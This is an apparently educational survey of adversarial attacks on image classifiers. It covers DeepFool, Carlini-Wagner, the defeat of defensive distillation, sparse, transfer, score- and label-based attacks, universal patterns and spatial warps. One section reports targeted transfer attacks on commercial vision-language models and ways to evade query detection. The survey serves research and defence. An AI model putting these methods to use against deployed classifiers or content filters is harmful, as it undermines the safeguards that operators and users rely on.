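The smallest change depends on the norm. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker lowers both numbers by 20/7, about 2.86. The direction of each change follows the sign of its weight, as in FGSM. To change as few numbers as possible, the attacker lowers only b, by 5.

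With more than two classes, a boundary separates the current class from each rival. The attacker finds the distance to each boundary by dividing the current class's score lead over that rival by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, then projects the input onto the nearest boundary. The rival with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest score. If one rival trails by 2 with a weight difference of length 1, its boundary is 2 away, while a rival that trails by 3 with a weight difference of length 3 has a boundary only 1 away.

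A neural network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the label changes. Each time, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, using the input gradients as weights, and projects the point onto the nearest approximate boundary. For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. For example, if f(x) = x² − 1, the steps from 3 lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01, approaching the boundary at 1. Because the steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged the final change by 2%.

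On the networks of 2015, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. The table gives the average L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image:

| Network and data | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

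The comparison with FGSM is somewhat unfair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so most images received more noise than necessary. They also measured the changes in L2, although FGSM is designed for L-infinity. When they used L-infinity, on four smaller networks, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

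Adversarial training also worked less well when the changes were larger than necessary. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool examples barely changed the CIFAR-10 Network in Network's error on clean images, from 11.5% to 11.2%, and made the network about 40% more robust by DeepFool's own measure. The same training on FGSM examples raised the error to 21.2%. Doubling or tripling the DeepFool changes also made the network less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that such large changes can alter the true class of a digit.

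DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change. A minimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, since otherwise the attacker could slide along the boundary to a closer point. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found that DeepFool's changes often meet neither condition. They could typically shrink by about a tenth and still fool a CIFAR-10 network, and many met the boundary at a slant. In the corrected method, once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, the attacker computes the gradient there, keeps only the part of the total change that lies along that gradient, and continues from the resulting point. This cut the median L2 length of the change from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

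### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalised search of 2013 and tested each part of its design. For a target class t, their L2 attack works as follows:

1. Write each pixel value of the altered image x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust w by gradient descent to minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), where f measures how far the network is from answering t.
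3. Repeat with different values of c to find the smallest one that succeeds.
4. Round every pixel value to one of the 256 brightness levels. If this undoes the attack, adjust single values until it works again.

The function f is the logit margin. With Z(x′)ᵢ as the logit for class i, it is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

If the target "dog" has a logit of 2 and the leading class "cat" has 5, f is 3. It falls to zero when the two tie. If the confidence parameter κ is zero, f falls no further, and the search can then improve the result only by shrinking the change. If κ is 20, the search keeps widening the target's lead until it reaches 20.

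The tanh substitution avoids the need to clip pixel values, so the attacker can use any optimiser. Clipping after every step disturbs optimisers that build up momentum, and clipping inside the formula creates flat spots where the gradient is zero. The constant c multiplies the class term here, whereas Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance by it. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though values above 1 produced larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image with 10,000 gradient steps each, which takes far more computation than DeepFool.

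They compared seven choices of the objective f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded, but with the tanh substitution its average changes were 25% to 29% longer than those from the logit margin. Three objectives that used the softmax probabilities more directly succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images when the target was random.

Carlini and Wagner argue that these objectives are weaker because no single c suits them throughout the search. On the way from an original image to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises in a nearly straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first and steep near the boundary. The search needs an enormous c to make progress on the flat part (about a million on average for one objective), but on the steep part a c that large makes the distance hardly matter. The logit margin has a similar slope all the way,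 so one c works throughout.

They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it fits less well there because the logarithm removes the flat start. If the target's probability is p, the slope with respect to its logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 when p is tiny. A more likely handicap is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in its error, even after the label has changed. This would explain why attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded but made larger changes.

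The L2 attack succeeded on every image. When it targeted the easiest wrong class, the average length of the change was 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, with the Inception v3 network, the averages were 0.32 for the L2 attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. Forcing a random wrong class on ImageNet required an average length of 0.96, and forcing the least likely class required 2.22. A length of 0.32 spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception image changes each value by only about a sixth of a brightness step, so the rounding in step 4 matters.

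For L-infinity attacks, Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by a tenth each time all the changes were below it. Using the L-infinity norm directly works badly because it penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent lowers one value while another rises.

### How the attack defeated defensive distillation

In 2016 defensive distillation was one of the most promising defences. Its inventors, Papernot and colleagues, had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It relies on a temperature T, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give three almost equal probabilities. The defender proceeds in four steps:

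1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

A network has to produce logits about 100 times as large to give confident answers at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the sizes of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender sets T back to 1, these large logits push the softmax so close to 0 and 1 that the computer often rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The L-BFGS search and DeepFool then have no direction to follow, which is an example of gradient masking.

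Carlini and Wagner used the logit margin, which bypasses the softmax, and succeeded on every image in all three norms. For random targets, the average L2 length rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is proportionally large, but 0.60 is less than three brightness steps per value. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the length of the change on MNIST was −0.05. The old L-BFGS search also worked again once the attacker divided the logits by T. FGSM still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

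They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They generated adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network with different values of κ and tested them on other networks. Almost all the examples transferred to a second ordinary network at κ = 20, and to a distilled one at κ = 40. They recommended testing any new defence with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples transferred from another network.

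### Changing only a few pixels

Sparse attacks minimise the L0 norm, so they alter few pixels but may alter each one completely. No known algorithm efficiently finds the smallest possible set of pixels in every case (the problem is NP-hard), so all practical methods are approximate.

Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack changes an image two pixels at a time. For every pair of pixels, it uses gradients to estimate how raising their values would change the target class's logit (α) and the sum of the other logits (β). Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, it picks the one with the largest −α·β and sets both pixels to an extreme value. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet because checking all pairs in an Inception image would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

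Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed, freezes the least useful pixel at its original value, and repeats the process until the L2 attack fails. For random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, whereas the better of two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 58. On ImageNet, it needed to change 48 of 89,401 pixels to cause any error, 410 to reach a random target and 5,200 to reach the least likely class.

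The one-pixel attack uses evolutionary search to look for a single pixel whose change fools the classifier. Each candidate is a position and a new colour. The attacker repeatedly combines candidates and keeps those that bring the model closest to an error. The search requires the model's scores but not its gradients.

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) makes the number of changed values usable for gradient descent by replacing it with the sum of δ²/(δ² + σ) over all changes δ, with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the true count but varies smoothly. Each step also resets changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the network and falls while it does not, and there is no constant c to search for. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, the attack changed a median of 5 values and took 1.2 seconds per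 image, while the closest rival changed 7 values and took 232 seconds.

That median of 5 includes images the network already got wrong, which need no change. It is also a count of colour values rather than pixels, and the two counts can differ by a factor of three. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), for example, equates a budget of 120 pixels with 360 values. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers versions that count values, pixels or groups of pixels.

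Gradients are less reliable for sparse attacks than for faint noise, because changing a pixel completely moves it far outside the range where the network is nearly linear. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the gradient's predicted effect of adding one pixel with the true effect. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The paper's attack therefore uses gradients to suggest which pixels to swap, but keeps a swap only if it brings the model closer to an error. When the attack kept every swap instead, the networks still classified 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly.

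When this attack was limited to 5 of an image's 1,024 pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 6.0% of test images correctly. With 10 pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.1%. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had 3.3% accuracy when the attack was limited to 50 of 50,176 pixels. With a limit of 20 pixels, CIFAR-10 networks hardened against L2 or L-infinity noise had accuracies of 3.1% to 11.8%, while two trained specifically against sparse attacks had 34.8% and 58.0%. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found that attacks on adversarially trained networks generally have to alter more values.

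### Minimal-perturbation attacks in 2026

Several newer attacks for the L2 and L-infinity norms avoid the slow search over c by adjusting a budget. The attacker shrinks the budget after a step that fools the network and enlarges it after one that doesn't. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to convert a self-tuning version of PGD into a minimal-perturbation attack. They combined it with earlier methods, kept the smallest change that any method found for each image, and plotted robust accuracy against every budget. AttackBench, an earlier benchmark, scores single attacks by how close they come to the best such curve. Other attacks, such as the Boundary Attack described in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), follow the boundary using only the labels that the model returns.

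Scionis and colleagues tested 30 hardened networks at the usual perturbation budgets, allowing up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 29 of the networks in L2, but on only 13 in L-infinity. So an attack built for one fixed budget can still have a slight advantage at that budget. But we learn less from it about other budgets, and the ranking of networks can change with the budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the budget varied.

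On hardened networks, the smallest change that fools the classifier can be large enough to affect what a person sees. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows a CIFAR-10 ship that could pass for a car at first glance after a change of L2 length 1.12 against a robust model, but a horse that remained clearly recognisable after a slightly larger change of length 1.2.

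## Attacking a classifier without seeing inside it

Nearly all the attacks described so far are white-box attacks, which require the model's parameters, but commercial services keep these private. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call an outsider's attack transfer-based if the attacker cannot query the model beforehand, score-based if the attacker can submit images and read a score for every class, and decision-based if the attacker sees only the final label.

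### No access: why a surrogate can stand in for the target

With no access, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model and depends on transfer, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to shared non-robust features.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether an image attack transfers between two models depends on how similarly they respond to inputs, and that their internal workings can differ. Suppose one network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w holds the weights of the last layer. A second network stores the same internal numbers rotated, and rotates its weights to match. The two networks then give identical outputs, so any change to the image harms both equally. But if the rotation is random and the same change is made directly to each network's internal numbers, the harm to the second network, as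 a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, or about 0.04 when H is 512.

They also trained ten copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Perturbations of the images fooled unseen copies about as often as the copies they were built on, or slightly less often. Perturbations of internal layers rarely transferred.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the decision boundaries of different models are. Moving from an MNIST digit in an adversarial direction, they reached a network's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary lay only 0.32 from the first. An attacker who goes a little further than the minimal perturbation therefore tends to cross both. Adversarial training, in its early form, widened the gap to 0.63,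 but the attack allowed a length of 5, more than enough to cover it. (Spread over 784 pixels, a length of 5 is a visible change of about 0.18 each.)

The same study counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a model. For a small fully connected network, the average was 44, of which 25 also fooled a deeper one. For a convolutional network, the average was 15, of which 2 also fooled a second convolutional network. Transfer can also fail completely. The researchers built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were vulnerable to direct attack.

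According to Demontis and colleagues, as summarised by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Boundaries*, attacks transfer more easily when the target has large input gradients, when the gradients of the surrogate and target point in similar directions, and when the surrogate's loss varies little with the sample of data it was trained on.

### Momentum, varied inputs and ensembles

An attack that fits one surrogate very closely may transfer badly. Wang, Ge and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to build untargeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and tested them on other networks. The table gives the percentage misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and compares them with one another.

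| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| Momentum and averaging over nearby images | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 41.9 |

Taking ten steps doubled success on the surrogate but made the examples transfer worse than those from a single step. Momentum more than reversed the loss. The attacker keeps a running total of gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

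gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁ and xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Here μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives every step equal weight. The gradient's contributions for a pixel value build up when its sign stays the same and largely cancel when its sign keeps changing. The steady directions are more likely to reflect something the target shares.

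The attack in the last row of the table uses the average gradient at random points around the current image instead of the gradient at the image itself. Input-transformation attacks apply the same idea to larger changes. At each step, the attacker randomly resizes, shifts or crops the image before computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it cannot depend on exactly how the pixels align with one network's filters.

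The figures for the adversarially trained network hardly change from one attack to another. They include every misclassified image, so most of that 40% may be errors the network would have made without an attack.

An ensemble attack averages the losses of several surrogates and follows the gradient of the average. This discourages perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network. But the surrogates need to be different enough from one another. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from increasing their number from one to seven when all had the same design and training data.

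Researchers disagree about whether adversarially trained models make good surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made with them fooled a wide range of targets, and suggests that such models rely on general, meaningful image regions. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that robust surrogates did worse against ordinary targets, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found strong transfer among adversarially trained classifiers but weak transfer between them and ordinary ones. The disagreement may partly reflect how robust the surrogates were. *RobustBlack* used extremely robust models, and attributes its differences from an earlier study to that study's mildly robust ones.

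### A current case: commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text and answer in words. They describe an image instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so in a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a different picture and tries to make the model describe that one.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with transfer alone. Its method, M-Attack-V2, uses four openly available image encoders from the CLIP family as surrogates. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. The attacker changes each pixel value in the source picture by no more than a set limit, until the picture's embedding resembles that of the target picture. The method relies on the commercial model's vision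 component grouping images similarly.

An earlier version, M-Attack, compared one random crop of the source with one random crop of the target at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps were almost perpendicular, even when the source crops largely overlapped, so the steps partly undid one another. One cause was that the encoders are vision transformers with a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes what every patch contains. The other was that each new crop of the target changed what the source was being matched to.

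M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over several source crops at each step, which keeps the parts of the gradient common to the crops and shrinks the rest. It aims for mildly altered copies of the target image and of a few similar images. It also carries over past gradients as momentum and uses encoders with different patch sizes. Together, these changes raised the cosine similarity of successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2, where 1 means identical directions.

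The table gives targeted success rates at a limit of 16/255, in per cent:

| Model | M-Attack, 100 image pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 88 |

The results on 100 pairs are rough. Another comparison in the same paper, also on these models with a limit of 16/255, reversed the order of Astra and Luna, with M-Attack-V2 scoring 68% on Astra and 58% on Luna. The rates also depend on a lenient judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which decided whether each answer included the content of the target picture. When success required every keyword that people had assigned to the target, the rates on the 100 pairs fell to 20% for Astra, 16% for Sol and 48% for Claude.

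Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs for the three GPT-6 models. At 4/255, it succeeded on at most 20% for those models but still reached 57% on Grok. Viewers in the paper's human study missed many of the larger changes. Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points, which supports the case for varied ensembles.

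### Class scores: estimating the gradient or searching at random

If the service returns scores, the attacker can measure the gradient instead of computing it. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, give the standard finite-difference formula for the slope of an output f with respect to input value j:

∂f/∂xⱼ ≈ (f(x + βeⱼ) − f(x − βeⱼ)) / 2β

The attacker gets the classifier's score with one input value raised by a small amount β and again with it lowered by β, then divides the difference by 2β to estimate the slope. If the probability of "cat" is 0.700 with the value raised by 0.01 and 0.702 with it lowered by 0.01, the estimated slope is −0.1, so raising the value makes "cat" less likely. With the slopes for all the values, the attacker can take an ordinary gradient step.

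Each slope takes two queries to estimate, so a full gradient for 150,528 values takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps take about three million. Practical versions estimate the slope for only a few values per step, or move all the values at once along random directions and average the results. A bandit method by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry needs even fewer queries because it starts each estimate from the previous one and treats blocks of neighbouring pixels alike.

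Square Attack estimates no gradient at all. It is a random search for changes that lower the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, moving every value up or down by the full limit ε.
2. Pick a random square, and reset all its values to ε above or ε below the original, with one random sign for each colour.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead has shrunk, and otherwise restore the old pattern.
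4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes.

Each trial in Square Attack uses one query. Changing a whole square in one direction is more effective than scattering random signs over it, because the first layers of a convolutional network combine neighbouring pixels and scattered signs mostly cancel. The attack also works against gradient masking, which makes it a useful part of AutoAttack.

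### Labels only: walking along the boundary

A label gives the attacker much less to work with. It stays the same under almost every small change to the original image, so there is no score to improve. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. For an untargeted attack this can be random static, and for a targeted one a real picture of the target class. The attacker then works back towards the original:

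1. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. Take a smaller step straight towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
4. Adjust the step sizes so that a reasonable share of trials succeed, and repeat.

The image moves along the decision boundary and gradually comes to look like the original. The method needs only labels, but a failed trial provides very little information.

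HopSkipJump, by Chen and Jordan (2019), uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. In each round, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Search along the straight line between the current wrong image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query many copies of this image, each shifted slightly in a random direction. Average the directions, with a plus sign where the label was wrong and a minus sign where it was correct. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wrong region.
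3. Move in that direction, halving the step if the label becomes correct, and begin the next round.

From the new position, the straight line back to the original usually crosses the boundary at a closer point than before. Progress stops when the line meets the boundary at a right angle, which is the condition for a minimal perturbation. With the published settings, round t tests about 100√t directions, so 30 rounds take about 11,000 queries.

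*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) reports that many earlier query attacks on realistic photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of queries. The score-based bandit method needed far fewer. In the paper's test on Inception v3 at 16/255, it succeeded on 96.9% of images, with an average of 888 queries per success. When capped at 100 queries per image, it succeeded on only 36.7%.

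### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify most of the images to which it is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced such patterns for image classifiers in 2017. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. When the current pattern doesn't fool the model on an image, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds that change to the pattern, and scales the pattern back to the budget. Applying the finished pattern to an image takes one addition and no queries.

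Building the pattern this way still requires a model's gradients. Co and colleagues noticed that the results look like procedural noise, the computer-generated texture that film and game artists use for clouds or marble, and tried using such textures directly as attacks. To make Perlin noise, they laid a grid over the image, gave each grid point a random slope, and blended the slopes into smooth hills and valleys. They added finer copies on top and passed the result through a sine function, which turned it into sharp bands. Four numbers control the pattern. They also tried Gabor noise, which is a sum of small striped blobs at random positions.

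They tested 1,000 random Perlin patterns on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again at 16/255. On Inception v3, the median pattern produced an error rate of 57.7%, compared with 27.0% for random noise of the same size. One of the strongest patterns had these effects on five networks:

| Network | Error on clean images | Error with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
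| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

The second column includes images that the networks already got wrong. On Inception v3, the pattern must have turned at least 65% of the originally correct answers wrong. Co and colleagues suggest that the noise activates the simple edge and stripe detectors in a network's early layers, which are similar across networks.

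With access to class scores, an attacker can also tune the four numbers to a particular image. Co and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the settings with the greatest expected improvement. With a cap of 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of images and averaged 7 queries per success. Raising the cap to 1,000 added only 1.2 percentage points, because four numbers can describe only a limited range of patterns. The bandit method searches a far larger space, so it is slower but eventually succeeds more often.

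Warnecke and Rieck's learned filters take even less computation to apply. A convolutional filter replaces each pixel value with a weighted sum of the values around it, so a 3 by 3 filter has nine weights per colour. The attacker adds the filter's output to the image. The weights are the same for every image, but the change follows each image's edges. Warnecke and Rieck found the weights by maximising a network's loss over a set of training images, with a penalty on large weights. Finding the weights requires white-box access to some model, but the filter can then be applied to an image in a single pass.

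*Almost for Free* gives two success ranges for 3 by 3 filters, 30% to 80% in one place and 45% to 94% in another. On VGG-13, a filter trained on only 100 images changed the label of 56% of test images, compared with 27% for a standard edge filter. The changes were fairly strong, typically 25 brightness steps per value. At that strength, filters trained on one network and used against another were 69% to 102% as successful as a filter trained on the target itself. With changes about a third as large, the lowest figure was 50%.

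Neither method gives the attacker much control over the wrong label, but some labels recur. "Window screen" was the label in 39.1% of successful attacks with one weak filter on a ResNet, and in 37.8% with the strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3. This label is not entirely arbitrary, because both changes add a fine, regular texture.

### Hard targets and suspicious queries

Targeted examples transfer much less readily than untargeted ones. An untargeted example only has to make both models wrong, while a targeted one has to make both give the same wrong label. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between network designs. In their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted transfer attacks and 10 for untargeted ones. Transfer between speech recognisers is also weak. M-Attack-V2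 shows that targeted transfer is now possible against some of the best commercial models, although matching the gist of a picture is a less strict goal than producing one label out of 1,000.

Query attacks have a different weakness. They send the service thousands of nearly identical images, so an operator can compare each new query with recent ones and block accounts that keep submitting near-copies. Co and colleagues argue that fewer queries make an attack harder to detect, and Warnecke and Rieck note that an application may reject large numbers of queries, but neither paper measures how often this would stop an attack. The risk of detection is greatest with a content filter that shows only whether it has blocked an image. Near the boundary, about half of HopSkipJump's test images fall on the blocked side, so the attacker would have to submit thousands of images that the filter flags.

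## Rotating, shifting and warping images

Noise attacks add something to the value of each pixel. A geometric attack moves the pixels instead, by turning, shifting or bending the picture. In symbols, the altered image x′ takes its value at position p from a nearby position in the original x:

x′(p) = x(p + τ(p))

where τ(p) is the displacement at that position. If τ is the same everywhere, the whole picture shifts.

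The usual norms are a poor measure of how much a rotation, shift or warp changes what a viewer sees. If a 224 by 224 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The change has an L-infinity size of 1, an L0 size of 50,176 (every pixel) and an L2 length of 388, the largest possible values for images of this size, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. An L-infinity noise budget of 8/255 would allow a shift of only about 1/32 of a pixel.

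### Searching rotations and shifts

The simplest geometric attack tries out rotations and shifts until one of them causes an error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker turn an image by up to 30° about its centre, then shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 on ImageNet. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

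u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu and v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

where θ is the angle and δu and δv are the shifts. The attacker therefore has only three numbers to choose. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- Grid search tries five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 775 combinations.
- Worst-of-ten tries ten random combinations and keeps the most damaging.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three numbers.

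The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, in per cent:

| Change to the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient search did about as much damage as a single random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, a lot of them low, as well as large flat areas on MNIST. An attacker who climbs from a random start can easily get stuck on a low peak. The loss over pixel values has many peaks too, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments they were about equally high, so it hardly mattered which one the attacker reached. Grid search avoids the problem by trying every combination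 on a grid, which is practical for three numbers (the angle and two shifts) but not for 150,528 pixel values. The grid also seems fine enough, since *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) repeated some of these tests with 7,500 combinations and found only slightly lower accuracy.

Grid search needs no gradients, so it also works as a black-box attack. It takes at most 775 queries, compared with about 11,000 for 30 rounds of HopSkipJump. Ten random queries were enough to fool the CIFAR-10 network on most images.

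Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 24.7% under the worst rotation alone and 66.2% under the worst shift alone. As a given image is rotated, the classifier may fail at one angle, recover a few degrees further on, and then fail again.

Moving a picture can push part of it out of the frame, so the classifier might fail because it is missing information. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

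A 30° tilt is easy to see, but the object stays recognisable, so these images still count as adversarial examples. One random transformation lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points, so a carelessly held camera could cause many of the same errors without an attacker.

### Smooth warps

An attacker who can move each pixel separately has far more freedom, and can cause errors with much smaller movements. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack of this kind called stAdv:

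1. Give every pixel of the altered image a displacement (Δu, Δv), which fixes the point in the original where it gets its value.
2. Look up the value at that point. Most such points fall between pixels, so blend the four surrounding values, giving more weight to the closer ones. This is called bilinear interpolation. For example, a point 0.3 of the way from a black pixel to a white one gets the value 0.3.
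3. Compute a cost with two parts. The first is Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, which falls as the classifier moves towards the target class. The second is a penalty on uneven displacement, multiplied by a small weight such as 0.05.
4. Use back-propagation to find how the cost depends on each displacement, adjust all the displacements to lower it, and repeat. This is possible because interpolated values vary continuously with the displacements.

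The penalty adds up the differences in displacement between each pixel p and its neighbours q:

Σ √( (Δu(p) − Δu(q))² + (Δv(p) − Δv(q))² )

A uniform shift of the whole picture adds no penalty, however large it is, but a pixel that moves while its neighbours stay still does. The search therefore favours smooth bending over scattered jumps.

stAdv fooled undefended networks on at least 99.9% of MNIST digits and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people original photographs beside their warped versions, each pair for two seconds. The participants chose the warped photograph as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. This is good evidence that the warps look natural, though people given more time might still spot a difference.

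Blurring often undoes adversarial noise, but it worked less well on warped images. When Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block, the CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 45% to 50% of warped images, compared with around 70% to 80% in similar tests on noise. An attacker who knew about the blurring and included it in the optimisation succeeded nearly every time.

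*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) adapts DeepFool to find small warps. The attacker needs to know how quickly a rival class's score, relative to the current class's, changes as a pixel takes its brightness from a slightly different point. This rate is the relative score's sensitivity to the pixel's brightness multiplied by the rate at which brightness changes across the image at that point. Suppose the relative score rises by 5 per unit of brightness, and brightness rises by 0.2 per pixel to the right. Taking the brightness from one pixel further right then raises the relative score by about 5 × 0.2 = 1.

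If D(p) is this product for pixel p, and f is the rival's score minus the current class's, the displacement is

τ(p) = −f · D(p) / Σ|D|²

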